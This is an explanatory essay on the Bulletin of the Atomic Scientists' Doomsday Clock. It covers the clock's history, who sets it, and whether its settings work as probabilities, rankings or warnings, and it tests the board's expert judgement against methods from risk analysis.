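# Scientific Assessment and Policy Advocacy in the Doomsday Clock and Other Catastrophic Risk Indicators

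## The Doomsday Clock and the bodies that publish risk indicators

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock whose time to midnight represents how close a panel of experts thinks humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit organisation in Chicago that publishes a magazine of the same name, has kept the clock since 1947 and now announces its setting every January. On 27 January 2026 the panel, called the Science and Security Board, set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

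A clock time of this sort is a symbolic risk indicator, meaning a single public sign that stands for an expert group's overall judgement of a catastrophic danger. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* reports that the Bulletin also runs a public dashboard tracking the threats it follows. The dashboard leaves readers to weigh the figures themselves, while the clock shows the board's judgement as one number, with the reasons in a separate written statement.

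IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched a similar indicator, the AI Safety Clock, in 2024. It also uses the image of midnight, but only for the danger of artificial intelligence escaping human control.

### Why the scientists founded the Bulletin

The Bulletin grew out of scientists' failed attempt to dissuade the US government from using the atomic bomb against Japan. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be able to build one. Szilard then worked at the University of Chicago on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. By June 1945 he was worried instead about how the United States would use the bomb. He, the Nobel laureate James Franck and several colleagues sent the US secretary of war what became known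 as the Franck Report. It urged the United States to demonstrate the weapon publicly in an uninhabited area and then use the threat to press Japan to surrender. When the report had no effect, the scientists circulated a petition against using the bomb, which nearly 70 project employees signed. The petition also failed, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

According to UChicago News, Szilard and many of his colleagues had formed the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago by September, and it soon dropped "of Chicago" from its name. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started its newsletter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' annual clock statements, including *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), list Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, first among the founders.

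The founders of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wanted to warn the public about what the new weapons could do. According to the Bulletin's account of its origins, they also worried that military secrecy might let leaders draw their countries into nuclear confrontations without the full consent of their citizens. John A. Simpson, a young Manhattan Project scientist who became the Bulletin's first chairman, thought it was new for scientists to claim a part in deciding what to do with their inventions. Rachel Bronson, who ran the organisation much later, told Physics World that the Bulletin was there to assert that "scientists should engage in political issues".

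The Bulletin has had a political purpose since its founding and was never a neutral scientific service, so policy demands in a clock announcement are consistent with its original role. The founders' intentions do not settle whether scientists should combine scientific assessment with policy advocacy.

### The cover of June 1947

The Bulletin was a plain newsletter for its first year and a half. In June 1947 it became a magazine and needed a cover. The editors wanted an image that conveyed a seriousness of purpose and "an urgent call for action", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the clock statement for its seventieth anniversary. Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project. She first considered the symbol for uranium, then drew the last quarter of a clock face with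 the hands at seven minutes to midnight.

Langsdorf, the artist who designed the clock, set the hand at seven minutes to midnight because she liked how it looked, not because anyone had estimated the risk. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' online timeline, calls the design purely aesthetic. The clock became an indicator only in 1949, when news came of the first Soviet atomic test and Rabinowitch, after consulting colleagues, moved the hand from seven minutes to three. Every later setting therefore starts from a baseline chosen for its looks. This does no great harm if people read the clock only for whether the hand has moved closer to midnight or further away, but it matters much more if they read the minutes as a quantity.

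### What midnight stands for

In the early years, midnight meant nuclear war. When Rabinowitch moved the hand to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, the Bulletin wrote that a few more swings of the pendulum would bring atomic explosions "from Moscow to Chicago". The minutes were never a forecast of when war would come. In 1949 the magazine had told readers that they had reason for deep alarm, but that it was not advising them that doomsday was near.

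In 2007, the Bulletin's board widened the clock's meaning to include climate change and new technologies, especially in the life sciences. Kennette Benedict, who had become executive director in October 2005, pushed for the change. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025), she told Mecklin, the magazine's editor, that some board members feared the change would dilute the mission, and that the *Chicago Tribune* made the same complaint about climate change. She answered that the founders had been interested in all sorts of technologies and that she was returning to their idea.

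Some evidence supports her reading. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, which documents the history of the Manhattan Project, dates the Bulletin's first writing on climate change to the 1950s. When the clock's hand moved in 1980, the editors blamed "crises of resources" and spreading irrationality in the conduct of states, as well as the stalled arms talks. But coverage in the magazine did not mean that a subject counted in setting the clock, which remained mainly a nuclear clock until 2007.

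The broader remit made midnight harder to define. Bronson conceded on the University of Chicago's *Big Brains* podcast that climate change has no clear before and after, as a nuclear exchange does. She defended the metaphor because the climate has irreversible tipping points, whose effects people may not feel until years later. Descriptions of midnight now vary. The 2026 statement uses the word "apocalypse", while *Doomsday Clock 2026*, a CNN report (Rogers, 2026), describes midnight as the moment when people will have made the Earth uninhabitable. These are different events, since a war could end civilisation and still leave the Earth habitable.

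### Who sets the hands

Rabinowitch made every change to the Clock until he died in 1973. He was a leader of the international disarmament movement, talked constantly with scientists and policy experts in many countries, and explained his decisions in the magazine. In *The Doomsday Clock*, an interview with the Canadian magazine The Walrus, Bronson gives a short account in which the job passed directly from Rabinowitch to the Science and Security Board. According to the timeline of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, however, the board of directors took over in 1973 and consulted outside experts before each decision. The Science and Security Board was created only in 2008, when the directors voted to split their board in two.

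Benedict had asked for the split between a governing board, which would look after money and communications, and a board of experts, which would advise on editorial content and decide on the clock. She believed the change deepened the Bulletin's scientific authority. She had an interest in judging her own reform favourably, but the split did take decisions about the clock away from the people responsible for the organisation's finances.

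The Science and Security Board now consists of eighteen experts, chaired by Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago. They meet twice a year to discuss events, policies and trends. They consult colleagues in other fields and the Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent supporters that included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026, but the Science and Security Board makes the decisions. Its membership includes people from well outside the natural sciences. A 2024 list on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page includes the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, the microbiologist David Relman, the political scientist Scott Sagan, a retired air force general, several former White House officials and, as executive chair, Jerry Brown, the former governor of California.

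The same page lists several duties the board has besides the clock. Members offer the Bulletin "objective external perspectives", serve as its editorial advisers and represent it in the press and on television. They therefore both judge the danger and help present that judgement to the public.

### The settings since 1947

The Walrus counted 24 moves up to 2022, eight away from midnight and sixteen towards it. The clock has since moved towards midnight three more times, for a total of 27 moves. The table gives the turning points, with reasons condensed from the Bulletin's timeline.

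| Year | Setting | Who chose it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Martyl Langsdorf | Cover design |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Eugene Rabinowitch | American and Soviet thermonuclear tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Eugene Rabinowitch | Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Board of directors | End of the Cold War; first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty |
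| 2007 | 5 minutes | Board of directors | North Korean nuclear test and fears about Iran; climate change added |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Science and Security Board | Nuclear and climate danger, with online information warfare weakening the response |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Science and Security Board | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Science and Security Board | Leaders' failure to change course |
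| 2026 | 85 seconds | Science and Security Board | Great-power rivalry and a "failure of leadership" |

In 1991, after a vigorous debate, the directors set the clock to seventeen minutes to midnight. Langsdorf had drawn only the final fifteen minutes, so the hand had to go outside the original design. Since then it has moved away from midnight only once, by one minute in 2010, when the Bulletin saw hope in the Copenhagen climate conference and in new arms talks between the United States and Russia.

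The Clock's moves have also become smaller. Rabinowitch and the directors moved the hand by whole minutes, sometimes five or more at a time. The Science and Security Board moved it by half a minute in 2017 and again in 2018, and in 2020 it began announcing the time in seconds. *Closer than ever* (2025), from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, announced a move of one second.

Over the same decades, setting the clock became a public event. For most of the clock's history, readers had learned of a change from the magazine's cover. The Bulletin held its first press conference in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, where Benedict then worked. The foundation's communications staff envied the clock as a way of reaching the public, and this persuaded her to join the Bulletin. For the 2007 announcement, which CNN carried live, she had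 Michael Bierut of the design firm Pentagram redesign the clock, linked the Royal Society in London with an auditorium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and brought in Stephen Hawking.

The clock remains at 85 seconds to midnight, where it was set in January 2026. UChicago News gave that time when it last reviewed its explainer in October 2026, and the same time appears in the header of the web page for the magazine's latest issue, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026). Bronson told The Walrus in 2022 that the board reserves the right to move the clock at any time, but the board has not done so since January. The next announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

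### Assessment, evaluation, recommendation and campaigning

Arguments about the clock go wrong easily, because people use "science" and "politics" as if every sentence in an announcement belonged wholly to one or the other. Four narrower terms help:

- An assessment is a statement of what is the case, what causes what, or how likely something is.
- An evaluation is a statement that a state of affairs or an act is good, bad, acceptable or reckless.
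- A recommendation is a statement that someone should do a particular thing.
- Campaigning is organised effort to get others to adopt a recommendation.

Advocacy includes both recommendation and campaigning. The Bulletin's founders did both, and they also made assessments and evaluations. Szilard and Einstein gave Roosevelt an assessment when they told him that an atomic bomb might be possible. Szilard made an evaluation when he called the bombing of Hiroshima "one of the greatest blunders of history". The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, and scientists campaigned by circulating a petition within the Manhattan Project. Much the same people did all of this within about six years, drawing on the same expertise. But someone could accept their physics and still reject their advice about Japan, since the advice also rested on views about war, diplomacy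 and the value of the lives at stake.

A clock setting combines so much in one number that it is hard to tell which of these things it is. This raises three questions about the Doomsday Clock and its imitators: how the experts who choose a setting justify it, where their assessment of the danger ends and their advocacy begins, and whether artificial intelligence belongs in the same indicator as nuclear war and climate change.

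## What a clock setting claims

Readers can interpret the Doomsday Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight as a probability of catastrophe, a ranking of this year's danger against that of earlier years, a report only that the world has become more dangerous since last January, or a warning. A warning is meant to influence people and is not true or false in the way a measurement is. People at the Bulletin have used all four readings, and each needs different evidence. The number fails as a probability and works only partly as a ranking. It works better as a report of the direction of change, although the moves get harder to interpret as the hand nears midnight.

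### A probability of catastrophe

The Bulletin's leaders have disagreed about whether a setting is a probability. Kennette Benedict wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015) that the clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that the board studies past events and existing trends. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, later said in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that the clock "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe". Alexandra Bell, the current president, agreed with Benedict in January 2026, saying that the clock "does not predict the future", according to Medill's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*.

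Despite this denial, calling a situation dangerous says something about what may happen. An icy road is more dangerous than a dry one because a crash is more likely on it. Benedict herself compares the board to a doctor who studies X-rays and laboratory tests, talks to the family, and then makes a prognosis, judging what could happen if nobody treats the condition. The board has also made claims about probability in words. According to the timeline of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board's announcements in the years before 2017, when the hand stood at three minutes to midnight, warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high". It remains doubtful whether the number of minutes adds anything to such warnings.

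Between 1991 and 2026 the distance to midnight shrank from 17 minutes to 85 seconds, a twelfth of what it was. Between 2025 and 2026 it shrank from 89 seconds to 85, a drop of 4.5 percent. Neither figure shows how much the probability of catastrophe rose without a rule relating distance to probability. If halving the distance doubles the annual probability, then the probability in 2026 is twelve times what it was in 1991, but the clock gives no starting value. If the probability in 1991 was 0.1 percent a year, it is now 1.2 percent, and at that rate the world has an 89 percent chance of getting through the next ten years. If it was 1 percent, it is now 12 percent, and the chance of getting through ten years falls to 28 percent. If it was above 8.3 percent, the rule gives a probability for 2026 of more than 100 percent, which is impossible.

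Other rules would fit the clock face equally well:

| Possible rule | 1991 (17 minutes) | 2025 (89 seconds) | 2026 (85 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the distance doubles the annual probability, starting from 1% | 1% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Halving the distance adds one percentage point, starting from 1% | 1% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| The annual probability equals the share of the last hour that has gone | 71.7% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

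Humanity's survival rules out the bottom row. Even at its 1991 figure, the chance of surviving the 35 years since would have been less than one in ten billion billion. No comparable evidence decides between the other two rows, whose 2026 figures differ by a factor of more than two and a half.

The Bulletin has published no rule that links seconds to probabilities. Its editor, John Mecklin, says in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* that the setting is the best judgement of top experts and does not come from "some sort of equation". The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, an interview after the 2018 announcement. A probability of catastrophe also needs a period, such as a year or a century, and the settings do not include one.

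The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, doubts that anyone could give a good estimate of the probability of a rare catastrophe. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a stated probability is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". His point applies to every estimate of such an event, including a clock setting. Still, if one expert puts the danger at 2 percent a year and another at 10 percent, readers can see that they disagree. The same two experts could both set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and readers would not see the disagreement.

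### A ranking of years by danger

Clock settings can be read as a ranking, in which a year with the hand nearer midnight was more dangerous than a year with the hand further away. This reading doesn't require probabilities or a measure of how much more dangerous one year was than another. The Bulletin relies on this ranking whenever it announces that the clock is closer to midnight than ever. In 2020 its board called the international security situation more dangerous "than it has ever been, even at the height of the Cold War". Krauss also treated the settings as a ranking when he told The New Republic that a difference of ten seconds meant little, but that it was significant for the clock to have equalled its record.

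In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker objects that the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, but at five in the "far calmer 2007". If settings rank years, 2007 was the more dangerous, which few people would believe. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (Chivers, 2020) recounts that President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even. Kennedy did not know about one of the worst moments. The captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American warning charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and his political officer agreed. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked them out of it.

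Chivers grants that the editors could not have known about Arkhipov and that the crisis began and ended too fast for them to reset the clock. But they did not move the hand towards midnight afterwards either. They next moved it in October 1963, back from seven minutes before midnight to twelve. The Bulletin wrote that the new test-ban treaty "strengthens the slim hope" of escaping nuclear war, according to the announcement reprinted by ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who work in national security.

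The Bulletin has given two conflicting replies to the objection. Eugene Rabinowitch, who set the clock in 1962, explained that it was meant to show "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" in the nuclear age, not the ups and downs of the power struggle. On that principle, he should have left the hand alone during the Cuban missile crisis even if he had known everything about it, including the submarine. Writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015, Benedict answered that too little was known during the standoff about its circumstances or how it would end. Her answer implies that better-informed editors might have moved the hand. It is also the weaker reply, because the lack of information did not last. *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette* (Wargowski, 2022) discusses editorials about the crisis that the Bulletin published between December 1962 and February 1963, and the hand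 stayed at seven minutes throughout those months.

Rabinowitch's principle is reasonable. An insurer judges a driver by his habits over years rather than by a single near miss, but a near miss is still evidence about those habits. If Kennedy's lower figure was right, and that risk is spread over the four years from 1960 to 1963, the crisis alone contributed nearly 10 percent a year. Anyone who still ranks 2007 as more dangerous than 1962 must believe that 2007 was worse than that, that Kennedy exaggerated (Chivers allows that he may have), or that the crisis was a fluke that revealed nothing about the underlying danger. The last is hard to accept, since the crisis was so dangerous because large arsenals were on hair-trigger alert and governments expected the worst of each other, and both conditions outlasted it.

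Rabinowitch's defenders can point out that the crisis frightened both governments into setting up a direct communications link and signing a treaty, so the continuous danger had fallen by late 1963. This supports the move to twelve minutes but not the setting of seven minutes in 1962.

A broader version of the objection compares decades rather than single crises. During the 1960s and 1970s the clock ranged from seven to twelve minutes to midnight, and in 2015 it stood at three. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* calls it impossible to argue that overall nuclear danger was greater in 2015 than in those two decades. Rabinowitch's distinction does not answer this objection, because both sides of the comparison are levels of continuous danger. The Bulletin could answer that the clock has included climate change since 2007, so the hand can be nearer midnight even when nuclear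 danger is lower. The ranking would then depend on how the board combines different dangers into one setting. That answer also would not defend the 2020 claim, which was about international security.

Chivers attacked the 2020 setting on this ground. He thought it ridiculous to rate 2020 as more dangerous than 1953, when both superpowers had just tested hydrogen bombs, and he argued that no two huge and hostile nations were still confronting each other. His argument was strong in January 2020 but is weaker now, and although he may have been right then, that doesn't make the board wrong in 2026. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia was days from expiring when the board made its decision in January 2026, according to The Independent's *Doomsday clock time*.

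Later boards have not clearly kept to Rabinowitch's rule. In 2023 the board moved the hand from 100 seconds to 90, "largely (though not exclusively)" because of the war in Ukraine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That move can fit the rule, because an event can change the continuous danger, as the first Soviet atomic test did in 1949. The war had already lasted nearly a year, and the board argued that it was eroding norms of conduct on which responses to other global risks depend. The reasons given in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the rule. Bell spoke of three military operations "under the shadow of nuclear weapons", and The Independent lists the border clashes between India and Pakistan among her examples. Rabinowitch said the clock did not register events of this kind. If a clash between two nuclear powers counts in 2026 and the missile crisis did not count in 1962,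 the two settings follow different rules and nobody can rank them against each other. Ranking the settings since 2008 is safer, because one board has made every decision, though its members have changed.

### The direction of change since last year

Krauss told The New Republic that what matters is "not the clock's absolute value but the derivative", the mathematical term for a rate of change. He meant that people should look at whether the hand has moved forward or back. This is a much easier judgment for the board, because its members only have to say which of two consecutive years, both fresh in their minds, was worse.

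The Bulletin can still misjudge the outlook. When it moved the hand away from midnight in 2010, it wrote that "we are poised to bend the arc of history" towards a world without nuclear weapons. Two years later the hand was back at five minutes to midnight. An unchanged setting is also easy to misread. In January 2016 the board left the hand at three minutes but warned that the probability of catastrophe was very high, so it did not mean the setting as reassurance.

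The sizes of the Clock's moves have become hard to interpret. Recent moves have been smaller even as a proportion of the time left to midnight. The moves of 2017, 2018 and 2020 each cut that time by between 17 and 20 percent, the 2023 move cut it by 10 percent, and the 2025 and 2026 moves cut it by 1.1 and 4.5 percent. The 2025 move was the smallest both in seconds and as a proportion, yet the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told readers that, because the world was already so close to the precipice, "even a single second should be taken as an indication of extreme danger".

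In that sentence, the clock's closeness to midnight indicates extreme danger, and the clock already showed that at 90 seconds, before the hand moved. If a one-second move and a ten-second move both mean extreme danger, readers can no longer tell from the size of the move how much worse the year was. They have to get that from the written statement.

Krauss had expected this in 2018. He agreed that "the real estate is shrinking" and said further moves would probably be smaller, because people want some space left before doomsday. Statisticians call this problem a ceiling effect. When readings are near the end of a scale, real differences between them stop showing. For example, an examiner who has given a good essay 98 out of 100 has almost no marks left for a much better one.

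If the board keeps moving the hand towards midnight, it will run out of room. At four seconds every January, the hand will reach midnight in 2048, regardless of what happens in the world. If the board instead removes 4.5 percent of the remaining distance each year, the hand will never reach midnight, but the moves will keep shrinking. After fifteen years, the hand would stand at about 43 seconds and a normal move would be about two seconds. Old and new moves already can't be compared by size. In 1995 the directors moved the hand three minutes closer to midnight, from 17 to 14, as hopes for a large peace dividend after the Cold War faded. The board could not repeat that move today, however bad the year, because only 85 seconds remain.

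The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first counted in seconds in its *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020), and defended the change by comparing the world's situation to the last two minutes of a half in American football. Play breaks for a two-minute warning, after which teams make different calculations and "every second matters". The comparison explains why the Bulletin wanted a more urgent unit, but not what the unit measures. Seconds in football run out at a known speed and the half ends when they are gone, whereas the Doomsday Clock's seconds pass only when a board decides that they have.

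Critics object to the crowding of settings near midnight. A writer in UnHerd mocks the slicing of the last minutes into "finer and finer fragments". In *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, the journalist James Ball (2023) complains that the hand has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight, which he likens to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. His figure is about right if the dial represents a whole day, of which 17 minutes is 1.2 percent. But his comparison fails as a complaint about the clock's whole history, because on Langsdorf's fifteen-minute dial the hand has moved from beyond the safe end to within a tenth of the dial's length from midnight. It is much fairer as a criticism of the settings since January 2018, which have all been at two minutes or less. Ball writes that "If you're always on red alert, you're never actually on red alert", and readers who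 have seen only such settings for more than eight years have some reason to agree.

### A warning

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' own description of the clock fits none of these three readings. Its current question-and-answer page calls the clock "a design that warns the public" and "a metaphor". Krauss likewise said in 2018 that the clock exists to alert people to dangers they do not normally think about, because governments will do nothing if the public is unconcerned. On this description, a setting of 85 seconds would be no more true or false than a fire alarm, though people could still ask whether the danger is real.

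Juha Vuori's *A Timely Prophet?* (2010), published in *Security Dialogue*, analyses the clock as this kind of act, using the theory of securitization. Scholars of the Copenhagen School developed the theory to explain how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the standard definition. Somebody presents an issue as an immediate threat to the existence of something valued, called the referent object, and a relevant audience must accept this before it can justify emergency measures. A general who tells parliament that the nation will fall without conscription has made a securitization move, but the matter is securitized only if parliament is persuaded.

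Vuori starts from a gap in this theory. Other scholars had called for security studies to pay attention to images as well as words, and the clock gave him a long record of a powerful symbol used alongside words. He traces the clock's resets and treats them as moves to securitize or desecuritize, that is, to establish a threat or to take an issue out of the realm of emergency. On this reading, the hand's advance in 1953 would count as an attempt to raise the alarm and its retreat in 1991 as an attempt to lower it. The referent object in these moves is global, since the scientists, unlike a general speaking for one nation, ask people everywhere to see a threat to all of them.

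He then distinguishes the scientists' arguments, which "have pleaded to rationality", from the symbol, which has worked on people's sensibilities. Krauss acknowledged the clock's emotional appeal when he told The New Republic that he had misgivings about playing on emotions but thought scientists should use emotional tools if they had to.

Vuori concludes that images and symbols can help or hinder a securitization move, but he finds it hard to see how an image "without anchorage" could securitize an issue that no earlier process had institutionalised as a threat. In the study of images, anchorage means the words that fix a picture's meaning. The clock's history supports his view, since Langsdorf's cover design became an indicator only when Rabinowitch moved the hand and the magazine explained why.

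In a later article on the theory, Vuori distinguishes what a speaker does in saying something from the effects on those who hear it, and points out that one can tell only the first from the words alone. The Bulletin's statements show that the board is issuing a warning, but not whether governments or publics accept it. The headlines that follow each announcement show only that people have heard the warning.

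An audience can accept a threat that is not real. Pinker gives two examples of false alarms that people in power believed. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the possibility that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both would count as successful securitization. The theory describes how warnings work but does not address whether anyone should have heeded them.

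The board therefore still has to be right, even if it calls the clock a warning. A warning is misplaced if there is no danger, and a more urgent warning than last year's is misplaced if the danger has not grown. The claims that danger exists and has grown are assessments, and evidence can count against them. Chivers dismisses the clock as "PR" rather than scientific risk assessment, and objects to it because the Bulletin's name leads people to assume an objective measure behind the number. The Bulletin encourages this mistake by leading its announcements with a ranking, that the clock is the closest it has ever been to midnight, while describing a metaphor in its answers to sceptics. A reader who sees only the headline cannot tell that the claim about danger rests on the board's judgement and its written reasons, and that the 85 seconds add no evidence.

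## How the boards justify their judgements

The case for taking the Doomsday Clock seriously therefore rests on who chooses the setting and how. The Bulletin's leaders defend their procedure as the best way to judge dangers that nobody can measure. They are partly right, because the evidence on nuclear war is so limited that assessing the risk requires judgement. But researchers have better-documented ways of collecting judgements than a discussion that ends in one number.

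### How the board reaches a setting

The Science and Security Board works by discussion at its two meetings a year. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus that the clock's setting is a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. She said the members do not reach it by "feeding data into computers and pumping out a number", though many of the scientists make such calculations in their own work.

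The members have plenty of data to draw on, some of it published in the Bulletin itself. Its Nuclear Notebook column, which has run in every issue since May 1987, details the number, type and location of the world's nuclear weapons.

No board member can be an expert on everything the clock covers. In her interview with Esquire Singapore, Bronson asked how much an advanced climate scientist would know about neurology, and answered "Probably very little." The Bulletin therefore brings experts in all the subjects together to debate them. It then asks them to "set aside all nuance" and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same, a task she called very uncomfortable.

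A reporter for the Columbia Journalism Review attended the Bulletin's annual meeting in Chicago in November 2019. A few hundred people came, including funders. Scientists and policy specialists led workshops, and Jerry Brown, the executive chair, spoke at the banquet. Board members spoke freely about their doubts. Robert Socolow, a retired Princeton professor on the board, said in a presentation that he was "still going back and forth on nuclear energy", because nuclear power and nuclear weapons are linked. The guests did not hear the board debate where to set the Clock's hand.

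The board's experts choose the Clock's time, and the public gets their reasons in a written statement. John Mecklin, the magazine's editor, wrote the January 2020 statement, which described dangers and suggested remedies over seven pages.

### The argument for trusting the board

These descriptions of the procedure amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody can compare nuclear war, climate change and new technologies by measurement.
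2. Where measurement fails, discussion among well-informed people from each field is the best substitute.
3. The board publishes its reasons, so readers can judge for themselves.

The dangers behave differently. The historian Wellerstein (2023), in *Nuclear threats?*, points out that nuclear risk can rise within a week and cool within a year, while climate change offers "neither a sudden threat nor the hope of quick resolution". But people already make rough comparisons between unlike dangers. For example, Daniel Holz, the board's chair, said in a podcast interview that a black hole wandering near the Earth would threaten civilisation, but is so unlikely that the laboratory he runs to study such risks spends little time on it (Frazier, Holz and Patja, 2024, *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock*). The laboratory tries to work out how catastrophic each danger would be and how likely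 it is.

Those two questions apply to any danger, and the answers can share a unit, such as the chance that something kills ten million people before a given year. The estimates would be very uncertain, so the board is right that it cannot measure its dangers against each other, but it could still compare them on a stated scale.

The board's reliance on expert judgement about nuclear war has support from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, had proposed that prestigious scientific bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail. According to an article from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, his proposal led Congress to order a study. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), did not estimate that rate because the committee's task was to examine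 methods, not to carry out an analysis. It found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war and concluded that expert opinion is often all that is available for some parts of the problem. The evidence can therefore barely support the measured probability that some critics want from the Bulletin.

The committee also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, and easier to communicate. It was referring to comparisons between options or between types of threat, such as sabotage of a nuclear plant and a hidden radiation source, which help officials decide where to spend money. The conclusion does not extend to the clock, which shows only whether this year is worse than the last, because comparing whole years across every danger at once is a different and harder task.

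The fact that experts have to judge is not enough to support the second premise, because there are several ways to obtain their judgement. The committee recommended adapting the best practices of expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. Researchers who use it usually ask each expert separately for a number. In a meeting, by contrast, an eminent or confident member can influence the others before they have said what they think.

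Verbal descriptions of risk can hide disagreement, just as a clock setting can. Williams, Karger and colleagues recall in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of a successful invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs at 30 percent. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

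There is some evidence that pooling numerical forecasts works. In tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, teams that pooled forecasts consistently beat their competitors at predicting political events. However, most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Nobody has shown that pooled estimates are better than a good discussion for judging the danger of nuclear war over twenty years. The board can reasonably say that its discussions are a sensible way to judge, but it has no grounds for calling them the best way.

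### Four tests of an expert judgement

The third premise depends on what the published reasons contain. When nobody can check an expert judgement by measurement, readers can still put it to four tests:

- Traceability: can a reader see which evidence moved the hand?
- Repeatability: would another panel with the same evidence choose much the same setting?
- Calibration: can anyone score the judgement against events?
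- Openness about dissent: does the panel show how far its members disagree?

The second report from the same project, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), says that analysts should make their data and results "clear, traceable, and understandable" so that other people can inspect their assumptions. The clock statements partly meet this standard. In 2018, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the nuclear landscape "takes center stage" that year, so readers could see that nuclear weapons had weighed most. But a statement covers many developments without giving them weights, so readers cannot tell which would have been enough to move the hand, or what would have kept it still.

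The war in Ukraine shows how hard the board's reasoning can be to trace. Bronson told The Walrus in 2022 that the board had not moved the hand after Russia's invasion that February because it had already factored the rising tensions into its 2021 decision. Yet the clock had stood at 100 seconds since January 2020, so whatever the board factored in had not moved the hand. The board did move it in January 2023, largely because of the war. The two decisions are compatible if the war went worse than the board expected. But nobody could have known from the unchanged clock in early 2022 that it already allowed for trouble between Russia and Ukraine, or how much trouble it allowed for.

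The reasoning behind older settings is just as hard to trace. In 2015, when the board moved the hand to three minutes to midnight, The National Interest noted that it had last stood there in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly sixty thousand nuclear weapons. By 2015 there were far fewer. Something must have outweighed the reduction, perhaps climate change or the modernisation of arsenals, but the identical settings don't show how much the smaller number of weapons counted in the board's judgement.

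Repeatability is difficult to test because no second panel sets a Doomsday Clock from the same evidence. The closest comparison is with the National Academies committee. In 2023, when the clock reached a then-record 90 seconds to midnight, the National Academies published the committee's view that "whether the overall risks are increasing or decreasing with time is unclear". The committee was more certain that the uncertainties had grown, as powerful technologies spread and more nuclear powers compete. The comparison is imperfect because the committee set aside current events, including the invasion of Ukraine, and studied nuclear terrorism as well as war but not climate change. Even so, the clock's board gave a firm verdict on the direction of danger, and the committee declined to give one after considering much of the same nuclear history. In December 2024, Holz went further than his board's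 setting when he said that nuclear risk was arguably greater than ever, or at least comparable with that of the Cuban missile crisis.

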